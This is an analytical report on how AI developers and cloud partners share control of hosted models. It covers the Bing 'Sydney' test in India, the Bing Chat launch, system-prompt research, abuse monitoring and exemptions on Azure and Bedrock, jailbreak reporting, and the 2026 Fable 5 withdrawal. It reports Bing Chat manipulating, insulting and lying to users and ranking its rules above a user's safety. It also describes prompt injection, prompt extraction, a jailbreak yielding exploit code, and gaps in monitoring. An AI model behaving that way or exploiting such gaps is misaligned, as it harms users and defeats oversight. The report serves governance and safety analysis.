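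It is much less certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The evidence for it is that the November transcripts closely resemble what users met in February 2023, when Bing Chat did run partly on GPT-4, and that the complaints come from the right year and country. But Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020, apparently on more than one model, and could have given GPT-4 to a fraction of users while the rest continued with something older. The Sydney name also carried over from the old feature to the new product. If the standing instructions did too, two different models could have behaved in much the same way, which weakens the resemblance as evidence. The thread is good evidence that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot on the Indian public, but it cannot be used as a record of how the unreviewed model behaved.

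The claim that OpenAI advised against the test has even less support. Madhyamam attributes it to the New Yorker, but the passage on India that Mowshowitz quotes contains no such advice. A journalist could easily have mistaken OpenAI's reported warning about the later Bing launch, which Lokmat Times relayed, for advice about the test. Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time. If both claims are true, the advice came either from someone outside the leadership or from a leader who opposed the proposal but did not hear that Microsoft had gone ahead.

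Some people at OpenAI knew at some stage. They included the employee who approached McCauley, and Hilton's remark that the matter was ignored implies that others had the chance to pay attention to it. The accounts fault Altman for keeping silent at the meeting, which makes sense only if he already knew, but none of the published passages shows when he found out or from whom. Microsoft may have told nobody in advance, and Altman may have heard weeks later. The published accounts also omit the date of the meeting, which would help establish when he knew.

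### How the control loop failed

The joint board was supposed to control releases by approving or refusing them, but the release in India went ahead without its approval. The Bing team (or whoever at Microsoft ordered the trial) already had the model, the machines and the users, and needed nothing further from OpenAI to begin. The board had no way to stop a team that did not ask for approval.

The team's reason for making no request is unknown. It may not have thought of the trial as a deployment. The Sydney feature entered testing in India in late 2020, before the creation of the review it was supposed to pass, which Microsoft dates to 2021. Engineers who had been running the experiment for two years may have seen the change of model as routine maintenance, whereas OpenAI's safety staff saw it as the public's first exposure to GPT-4. Alternatively, somebody at Microsoft may have understood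 the requirement and gone ahead regardless. The word "breach" and the reported advice against the test would both fit that explanation, but the word comes from an OpenAI employee and the report of the advice may be a journalist's mistake. A clearer definition of deployment would help with a misunderstanding but do little about deliberate evasion.

Microsoft then mishandled the users' feedback. The users described the fault, copied out the replies and posted them on the company's own site, as a company would want testers to do. The complaint reached a representative who did not know that the product existed, and it apparently went no further. Parakhin therefore believed in February 2023 that the trial had run for a year without any complaint of this kind. Scott's point about the laboratory counts against Microsoft here, because people outside the laboratory had already found the problem. Within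 days of the public launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations because it had found that long ones could confuse the model. It might have done so before the launch if someone on the team had read the thread. This criticism holds even if Gupta was talking to an older model, since Microsoft says that it used what it learned from Sydney to build the new Bing.

The two firms seem to have exchanged hardly any feedback. No published account describes Microsoft reporting the trial to the joint board, before or after it began. When people at OpenAI found out, the board reportedly took no action, and Hilton's description suggests that nobody pressed the matter. The board could have asked Microsoft to suspend the trial, reviewed the model late, or at least recorded that the firms had departed from their own procedure. OpenAI's only real leverage was to hold back the next model until Microsoft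 gave an explanation, but that would have meant confronting its largest investor, on whose machines it trained and ran its models.

OpenAI's directors also had some control, since they oversaw the company's management, but they depended on that management for nearly everything they knew. McCauley told the court in 2026 that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions, TechCrunch reported. They learned about the India test from an employee who chose to speak up at the end of a meeting, a channel that works only when the right two people happen to meet. In 2024, when Hilton and Kokotajlo signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect staff who raise concerns about risk, Hilton wrote that an employee who realises that the company has broken a commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself" (quoted by Mowshowitz). OpenAI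 has since created a hotline for anonymous concerns. Management could learn about an incident like the one in India sooner through the hotline, but would gain no new power over Microsoft.

TechCrunch counts the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though no published account gives him any part in ordering the test. The directors could remove their chief executive, but they had no authority over the Bing team or its managers. They reversed the dismissal within days, after OpenAI's staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him.

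## How the partner's changes alter a reviewed model

A safety review examines one version of a model under conditions the reviewers chose. Users of a partner product use that model, or a close variant of it, inside a system that the cloud partner has built around it. A result from the review may therefore not hold for the product, even when everyone has followed the procedure. For example, the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, excludes custom fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) from its analysis.

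Testing a model without the partner's changes can overstate the finished product's risks or miss some of them. When Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, it used no additional safeguards and deliberately tried to produce harmful answers, according to its report *The new Bing* (2023). A filter would stop some of the harms it found from reaching Bing users. Other faults appear only in the finished product, so testers of the bare model can't find them.

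### What the partner can change

The name "GPT-4" covers more than one set of weights, because developers save copies during training and go on changing the model afterwards. OpenAI's safety report compares "GPT-4-early", which was trained to follow instructions, with a version trained to be more helpful and harmless. If reviewers test the safer version and the partner deploys the early one, their results describe a different model from the one in use. A product may also use several models at once. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who had defended the Sydney trial, wrote on Twitter that Bing Chat used a cheaper model as often as possible to save computing capacity.

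The partner may also train its copy further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Both methods change the weights set by earlier training, so training for a new purpose may weaken what the model learned before, including when to refuse a request.

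The partner can change the model's input without changing its weights. Each time a user typed into Bing Chat, Microsoft's software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the metaprompt, which other firms call a system prompt and users do not normally see. Rewriting the metaprompt takes only a text editor, and Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* cites updates to it as an example of how AI applications keep changing. Microsoft changed Bing daily during the preview, and the joint board could hardly have met every day to consider the changes.

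Microsoft gave the model search access to keep Bing's answers tied to sources. Its early evaluations suggested that the model still strayed from those sources more often on some subjects, such as calculations, company earnings and exact dates or prices. Search also feeds the model text that neither firm wrote. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, and the model may follow them. Even a page without planted instructions can change the model's behaviour. A user named Marvin von Hagen had posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. As Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #1*, the chatbot found out and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Without search, the model could not have found out about his posts.

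Filters screen the text going into and coming out of the model. When one of Bing's classifiers flagged something, the product could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Filters can make a product much safer than the model inside it, but only against the kinds of harm their designers thought of.

The permitted length of a conversation also affects how the model behaves. The model receives its own recent replies as part of each new input, so one strange answer makes another more likely. A test made up of single questions will miss this effect.

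### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users in February 2023, with no limit on conversation length. The best-known failure came a week later, in a two-hour session with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. The chatbot declared its love for him and tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Roose admitted that he had been trying to push it out of its comfort zone (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). The chatbot also insulted other users, lied to them and sulked (Dixit, 2023, *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) and judged them definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen.

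People published these conversations because they were alarming, so they show how badly the product could behave but not how often it did. Microsoft had a broader sample. *The new Bing & Edge*, its blog post about the first week, reported that 71 per cent of ratings on the AI-written answers were a "thumbs up". That figure doesn't measure how often alarming conversations happened, because a user could like nearly every answer and still have one frightening conversation.

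Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It believed the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. Parakhin said on Twitter that the model mixed up who had said what and began predicting the user's next line instead of replying to the last one, so an argument led to more arguing.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft of something like this before the launch. OpenAI reportedly pointed to the risks of launching without more training and said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Dixit and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays the Journal's account without independently confirming it. The Journal's anonymous sources spoke after the failures had become famous, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts.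 OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a later launch, since ChatGPT competed with Bing. Still, OpenAI reportedly cited a lack of training as a specific cause for concern, and the failures that followed fit that warning well.

Microsoft says dozens of its experts spent hundreds of hours probing Bing Chat before release. The Decoder wrote in *Microsoft explains how its red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* that the chatbot did not seem to have gone through extensive security testing. Both can be right, because testers can spend many hours without testing for the right problems.

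To measure harmful content in Bing, Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful. A conversational agent used the templates to play a user and talk to Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those it gives to human linguists. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones, and used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content. This let Microsoft test thousands of conversations before launch.

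The templates could elicit only harms that someone had already imagined. The Microsoft researcher who led the work on harmful content had a team that had spent the previous eight months on a framework for measuring fairness-related harms, which did not obviously prepare them for a chatbot that declared its love for a user. The types of problem content Microsoft listed included violence, self-harm, hateful speech and illegal activity, and urging a man to leave his wife does not fit easily into any of these. Human agreement with GPT-4's labels would not have exposed the omission, because the people and the model were applying the same guidelines. Parakhin conceded that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible-AI issues. He added that the simulated user was less creative than real people and "very nice by default".

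### The limits on conversation length

Microsoft's quickest remedy was to cap conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, which it announced in another post also titled *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier exchanges from the model's input. Microsoft said most users found what they wanted within 5 turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

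Users objected, and Microsoft soon raised the chat limits to 6 per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). It also added a counter and a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative" (Microsoft). Parakhin explained that the settings used different prompts and differently trained models. A user who changed the tone was in effect switching to another system with its own safety properties.

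By 1 June the cap was 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). The session cap was twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so the company must have trusted its other changes by then. Dixit wrote that it took several months of extensive work before people could hold long conversations with the chatbot without unexpected outbursts.

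Bing's cap kept users away from the conditions in which the model failed, but it did not change the model's weights. A business that built its own chatbot on a hosted copy of the same model would not have had the cap, and would have needed to learn about the fault from Microsoft, the newspapers or its own customers.

### The dispute over the model's training

Bing Chat behaved worse than ChatGPT even though Microsoft described its model as the more powerful of the two. Within days of the launch, outside observers suggested that this was because OpenAI had given Microsoft an early copy of GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF, and Microsoft, in a hurry, had only fine-tuned it on sample conversations. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. This established the model family but not how the model had been trained, though some people took it as proof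 of the theory.

The dates favour the theory. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022, then spent about six months on further training and testing before releasing the model in mid-March. Microsoft had launched Bing Chat five weeks earlier. Its experts tested the "base" GPT-4 before they developed the chatbot, so Microsoft evidently had access to a version without the later training, though it may have deployed a different one.

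The model's behaviour also fits this explanation. A model that has learned only to continue text tends to repeat itself and follow whatever pattern the conversation has set, and Microsoft reported both faults. The Journal's account of the warning supports it too. A presentation by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, is weaker evidence. She described simulated conversations, automatic labelling and fine-tuning at some length and never mentioned RLHF. But the talk was for a general audience, and she said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, a term that can include RLHF.

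The main evidence against the theory is a late-2023 New Yorker article, written largely from Microsoft's point of view. It describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, and it calls the method RLHF. If they did this before February 2023, the simple form of the theory is wrong. But the article does not clearly date the work, and Microsoft could have done much of it after Bing Chat's launch, when it had strong reason to. Parakhin mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" on 1 March, about three weeks after the launch. Either RLHF was already under way at launch, or OpenAI supplied a better-trained copy soon afterwards.

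Hubinger offered a different hypothesis, that failures of this kind are harder to remove from larger models. If so, a model could have received the usual safety training and still have behaved as Bing Chat did. The transcripts therefore cannot show whether a model behaved badly because its safety training was missing, inadequate, or undone by later fine-tuning.

The February model probably lacked some training that OpenAI thought it needed, since both the reported warning and the dates support this. The claim that it had received no RLHF at all rests mostly on how the model behaved and on what Microsoft did not say. Neither company has published which copy Bing used or what each of them did to it. It is also not known whether OpenAI withheld its training data and methods to protect them from a competitor or had not finished. The joint board's predecessor reportedly approved the launch, and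 it may have seen results for the copy Microsoft deployed or for a different one.

### Instructions that no single firm can read in full

The system prompt can also make faults hard to trace when several organisations write parts of it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the developer supplies basic instructions, the deploying firm adds its own, and the user's message comes last. Earlier instructions take priority. Each organisation can generally see only the instructions it wrote, and the user usually sees none of them. If a firm's application begins to give biased answers, the firm therefore cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or a combination of the two.

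Asking the model to recite its instructions is not a reliable way to learn what they are. A prompt that Azure suggested to its customers told the model to decline such requests because its rules were "confidential and permanent", and if a model does answer, the answer may be made up. When users published what they took to be Bing's instructions, Parakhin indicated that the leaked versions lacked example conversations included in the real prompt.

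This account of who can see what is based on how the services work and on earlier research on supply chains. Neumann and colleagues studied a narrower question, whether information in a system prompt affects a model differently from the same information in a user's message. They tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian". In one condition, the system prompt told the model it was talking to such a person. In another, the user said "I am" followed by the description. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative the text was.

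For each group, the researchers took the most negative score that any audience received and subtracted the least negative. A large gap means the model's description of the group depended heavily on the audience. They averaged the gaps across groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive result means the system prompt had the larger effect.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
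|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

In five of the six models, information about the user had a larger effect when it came from the system prompt than when it came from the user, and each developer's larger model showed a bigger difference than its smaller one. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who serve to maintain economic inequality. When the user gave the same information, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

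A second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. In five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting the user's identity in the system prompt moved the ranking further from the default than putting it in the user's message. When the system prompt in one transplant scenario identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in a caricature of Black American speech. It also reversed the order of the second and third patients compared with its ranking when the user's message gave the same fact.

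The comparison does not isolate the effect of position, because the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user's message did not. That extra instruction may explain some of the difference, perhaps most of it. The study measured tone and rankings, not whether a system prompt makes a model more willing to help with something dangerous. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

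The flaw matters less for a developer and a cloud partner than for the study's thesis. Whether the cause was the position or the extra sentence, a short instruction that a well-meaning product team might write changed how the models described people and ranked patients. In Bing's case, Microsoft wrote the metaprompt and ran the model, so it could presumably read all the instructions in the input. OpenAI could read them only if Microsoft shared them. Neumann and colleagues want auditors to examine system prompts along with training data and outputs. An auditor of a partner product would need access to both firms' files, and would need to repeat the examination whenever either firm edited the prompts.

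## Filtering, monitoring and withdrawal once the model is running

A business that uses a hosted model writes its own application and system prompt, but every request the application sends passes through the cloud partner's machines. The partner can block a request, keep a copy of it or cut off the customer's access. The developer's role depends on the model and platform, so two requests to the same cloud can go to reviewers at different companies.

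### One request on Azure

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on an OpenAI model hosted on Azure, and a policyholder types a question into it. The insurer's software sends the question to Azure with a resource ID that identifies the insurer's deployment. Microsoft can tell from the ID which customer sent the request, but not which policyholder wrote it.

The insurer probably needed no vetting to get this far. All Azure customers can use most of the models Microsoft sells. A customer has to register only to use a model that Microsoft has designated "Limited Access", or to weaken the filters or the monitoring. Microsoft sets the eligibility criteria in each case.

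Microsoft's classifiers then check the question for harmful content, the model writes an answer, and the classifiers check the answer, while the policyholder waits. The model may also receive text that Azure adds from the insurer's documents or from a web page the question links to. OpenAI's staff take no part in this process. OpenAI influences this stage only through what it trained into the model earlier, including a tendency to refuse some requests.

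The model does not store the exchange, but Azure may. If the insurer uses a feature that needs a conversation history, Azure stores it in the insurer's own part of the cloud, where the insurer can delete it at any time. Microsoft's abuse monitoring has a separate store for prompts and answers that a person may need to read. Microsoft keeps each customer's material separate and in the customer's own region, even when the model ran on another continent.

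The monitoring software looks for content or behaviour that recurs, since one bad question is weak evidence about a customer. If it flags something, a Microsoft employee may read it. The reviewer works from a secured computer, needs a manager's approval for temporary access, and fetches items one at a time by their request IDs. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. These rules protect the customer's confidentiality, but they also mean that reviewers see only what the software has flagged, so no one is likely to find a pattern of misuse that it misses.

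Microsoft notifies a customer when it detects possible abuse, and it can slow down or suspend the customer's access, which can affect much more than the offending request. Le (2026), a startup customer, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Azure had reported suspicious activity after a single run. Le deleted the models involved but still couldn't deploy others several days later, and did not want to pay for support to find out why. A Microsoft moderator eventually explained that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the whole resource. In the insurer's case, a block like this would shut out every policyholder because of what one of them had typed.

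OpenAI receives none of the conversation, and Microsoft's data-privacy documentation does not describe sending it any summary. If several customers' users discover the same weakness in the model's refusals, Microsoft may see the pattern and can suspend the customers or adjust its filters. OpenAI could train the weakness out of the model, but only after hearing about it from Microsoft or finding it on its own service. The contract between the firms may require Microsoft to pass on such findings, but no such term is public.

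### Customers who can turn the controls down

Every Azure customer can change how severe content must be before the filters act. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off, in whole or in part, or to modify the abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers requests only from customers managed by one of its account teams or belonging to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models.

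Under modified monitoring, at most the automated checks remain. Microsoft says detection may be less accurate without human review. If the checks find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. The customer can confirm its exemption by checking the "ContentLogging" setting, which is "false" when Azure is not storing its prompts for abuse review.

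The exemption has a reasonable justification. A hospital or law firm may be unable to let a supplier's employees read its records, and Microsoft knows far more about a customer with an account manager than about one that signed up online. But Microsoft approves the customer, and the danger may come from one of the customer's users or from someone who has stolen its credentials. The two exemptions are separate, and the published criteria do not rule out holding both. Requests from a customer with both would face no content filter or human review, only the model's own refusals and any remaining automated monitoring. Under Microsoft's criteria, OpenAI has no say in who is exempted.

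### Claude on Azure, and both developers on Bedrock

If the insurer replaced the OpenAI model with Claude, its requests could still go through Azure, but different rules would apply. According to Microsoft's documentation for Claude, the customer agrees to Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic rather than Microsoft is the "processor" of the data, the party that handles it on the customer's behalf. InfoQ (2026) reported that this holds even for the version hosted on Azure. Automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust and safety team, so a customer's data may leave Azure.

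Anthropic thus gets feedback from Azure that OpenAI does not, but loses some customers as a result. InfoQ quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a large Dutch bank would not allow the use of Claude through Azure for this reason. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* cites a report that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because using the model required storing prompts and answers for 30 days.

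Anthropic required the storage because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that an attacker may send hundreds of variations that each look harmless, and that an espionage campaign may be visible only when somebody examines its requests together. "Covered Models" are those whose capabilities Anthropic thinks call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's rules for these models apply on every cloud that offers them, according to its *Covered Models*.

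AWS at first enforced the requirement on Bedrock through a software setting. The platform listed Fable 5 as unavailable until the customer switched on "provider_data_share", which sent the customer's traffic to Anthropic. AWS introduced the setting at the same time as the model, without warning customers' security teams, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Bedrock also logged changes to the setting separately from its ordinary events, so a customer's monitoring tools could miss the moment when an employee began sending company data to Anthropic.

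AWS has since taken over storage and human review for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and shares none of the stored material with Anthropic. In April 2026, AWS was still telling customers that its abuse detection involved no human review. It changed this basic rule of the service within a few months because of one model.

Anthropic had demanded the data partly to study attacks and repair its safeguards, but AWS now holds the data on Bedrock. AWS said in April that it might share classifier statistics with developers, but the European cloud version of its newer page does not mention them. Anthropic may still receive findings under a private agreement. If it does not, the storage requirement on Bedrock no longer gives Anthropic much of the benefit it was meant to provide.

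| Model and platform | What the abuse monitoring keeps | Who may read it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Flagged samples, unless the customer is exempt | Microsoft employees | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Covered Models on Azure | All traffic, for at least 30 days by default | Anthropic's approved reviewers, if flagged | Flagged content |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock, apart from the openly released ones | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Nobody; software checks it | No prompts or answers |
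| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS employees, if flagged | No prompts or answers |

Google Cloud follows the Bedrock pattern in at least one respect, since Anthropic states that data from Covered Models used through Google Cloud stays in Google's environment.

Eligible customers can also ask AWS to keep none of their traffic to OpenAI's models. For Fable 5 and 5.1, eligible customers can have the same arrangement until the end of 2026, when Anthropic plans to move them to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this scheme, customers could keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control while automated checks run on the data. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic developed the scheme after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, many of which found data retention difficult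 to accept. The scheme is a sensible compromise for honest customers with confidential records, but it is weaker against dishonest ones unless its design prevents customers from deleting or altering the evidence against them.

Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers exempt from storage, and that it may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. On Bedrock, Anthropic would presumably need AWS to tell it about the misuse first.

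### Who enforces the limits on GPT-6 Astra

Access rules matter more when a model can do serious damage. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber functions and released the rest in stages through its own services, Azure and Bedrock.

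Control over access to GPT-6 Astra differed by channel. OpenAI first offered it to customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme (Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Azure initially offered it through a Limited Access Program (Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and Microsoft decides who qualifies for limited-access models. The restriction soon ended, and by 14 September Microsoft had changed the headline of its announcement to "generally available" (Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AWS also describes the model as generally available on Bedrock, where each customer's administrators control which employees and programs can use it.

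Once a model is generally available, the limits on dangerous use have to come from the model and the software around it. AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* describes automated safeguards that watch for misuse in real time and can pause or stop activity that exceeds set limits. They operate inside Bedrock, where AWS says even its own operators cannot read prompts and answers while the model is processing them. OpenAI apparently sets the limits and AWS runs the machines that apply them, and neither has a person watching the conversation. A legitimate security team will complain if the safeguards wrongly stop its work, but the firms must rely on automated checks of the flagged traffic to discover that an attacker has got past them.

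OpenAI also decides who can use its specialised cyber models. In August 2026 AWS began offering Daybreak Red, which gives access to a model that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, and Daybreak Blue, which gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Customers must first enrol in OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to AWS (2026). AWS then checks the customer's permissions on each request and keeps the access logs. It does not require customers to share any data with OpenAI, and they can ask AWS not to keep any traffic that its classifiers flag.

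OpenAI judges whether an applicant is trustworthy, but AWS is better placed to find out whether that judgement was right. A customer might pass the vetting and later hire a malicious employee or have its credentials stolen. AWS could suspend the customer, but its abuse-detection documentation does not mention informing the developer, so OpenAI might leave the customer enrolled and able to use the restricted models elsewhere.

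The problem is wider than the cyber models. If Microsoft suspends a customer for abusing Astra, the customer can apply to AWS or go directly to OpenAI. Neither Microsoft's data-privacy documentation nor AWS's page on abuse detection describes a shared list of suspended customers. Only OpenAI deals with all three channels, so it is the natural firm to keep one. Trusted Access for Cyber already gives it a list of approved customers for its riskiest models, and adding suspensions would require sharing only names and reasons, not prompts. Competition law and privacy rules might complicate even that, and a mistaken report could damage a customer's business on every cloud.

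### Where a fault report goes

A fault in a partner's product may come from the model or the application, so a person who finds one may not know which firm to tell. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had this difficulty even though he worked for one of the firms. In his own time, he tested Microsoft's AI image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and late in 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the model's safeguards. By his account, Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and took it down after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

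In January 2024, Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI replied that it had investigated his report immediately and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said the technique did not bypass the filters in its own image products either. It added that it had pointed Jones to OpenAI because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed on his feedback.

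In March Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. This time his main complaint was about the product, by then called Copilot Designer. He said it produced violent and sexualised images even for innocuous prompts, and he asked Microsoft to withdraw it from public use until it had better safeguards. Microsoft answered that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for investigating them.

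The firms' January replies may both have been accurate without answering the March complaint. A product that shows disturbing images to someone who did not ask for them is faulty even if nobody has bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI could reduce the problem by retraining the model and Microsoft by tightening its filters, and each could reasonably think the other's remedy better. Jones's first report did reach both companies, so the channel between them worked to that extent. But Microsoft asked Jones, its own employee, to take the report to OpenAI himself, even though it might equally have exposed a weakness in Microsoft's product.

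Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5, which Amazon was hosting, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. On 11 June 2026, two days after the model's release, Amazon called Trump administration officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

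Axios does not report whether Amazon went to Anthropic first. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the fault or paused access, which suggests Anthropic knew something about it before the shutdown. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for security advice and that it keeps those discussions private. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a financial reason to settle the matter quietly. Its decision to call the government suggests it took the finding seriously.

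Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and concluded that all of them could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not a wholly independent judge, but her point is hard to dismiss because a model that helps people repair software must be able to find the flaws in it.

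The firms had not agreed on how to judge the seriousness of the fault. Anthropic has since begun drafting a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

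With a common scale, two firms that disagreed would at least be judging the same thing. But scoring still requires judgement, and the developer has an interest in low scores. The draft, as Anthropic described it in June, also does not establish who must tell whom. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It did not promise to notify the cloud companies that were selling the model, nor did it ask them to bring their findings to Anthropic first.

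### Who can repair a model and who can switch it off

The June episode is also the best public evidence of how a developer withdraws a model from other companies' clouds. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take down Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The government issued a formal order under export control law at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

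The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking is even harder on a hosted model, because an application on Bedrock, like the insurer's claims assistant, may serve thousands of people whom neither Anthropic nor AWS can identify. A narrower restriction might have been possible if the firms had known more about the users, but learning more would have required a degree of surveillance that many customers already find unacceptable.

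Anthropic could disable the models on its own services. On Bedrock it had to ask AWS to do so, because the copies were in accounts that AWS runs and model developers cannot access. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*), and AWS complied. Anthropic disagreed with the US government's order to suspend access, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

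A government order backed the request, so the episode does not show what AWS would do if a developer recalled a profitable model on its own judgement. AWS might be contractually required to comply, or it might be able to contest the recall while customers kept using the model.

Repairing the safeguards took longer than shutting the model down. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. AWS could have added a filter to Bedrock, but only Anthropic could change the safeguards on every channel. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored its own services the next day and promised to return the model to the three large clouds as quickly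 as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock on 1 July.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of correction a developer should be able to make if a model proves dangerous after release: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting what it can do, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. A developer could combine them to suit the danger. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company reduces the number of prompts users can send each hour but exempts approved customers such as emergency services.

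O'Brien and colleagues wrote their advice for developers and assumed that the developer or another firm upstream still controls access. On Azure and Bedrock, the cloud partner holds much of that control. Microsoft and AWS can suspend customers, and Microsoft can also throttle them. The partner can restrict what the model does through its filters, and the developer can do so through training and classifiers. On Bedrock, the developer decides on a full shutdown and AWS carries it out, at least when the two agree.

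Some of the paper's other recommendations have since become practice, though its influence on the firms is unknown. It advised developers to prepare fallbacks for customers who lose a model, and Anthropic's other models remained available during the June 2026 withdrawal. It suggested dedicated response teams, typically working around the clock, like the one Anthropic promised afterwards. It also suggested exempting approved users from a restriction. In a rough parallel, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

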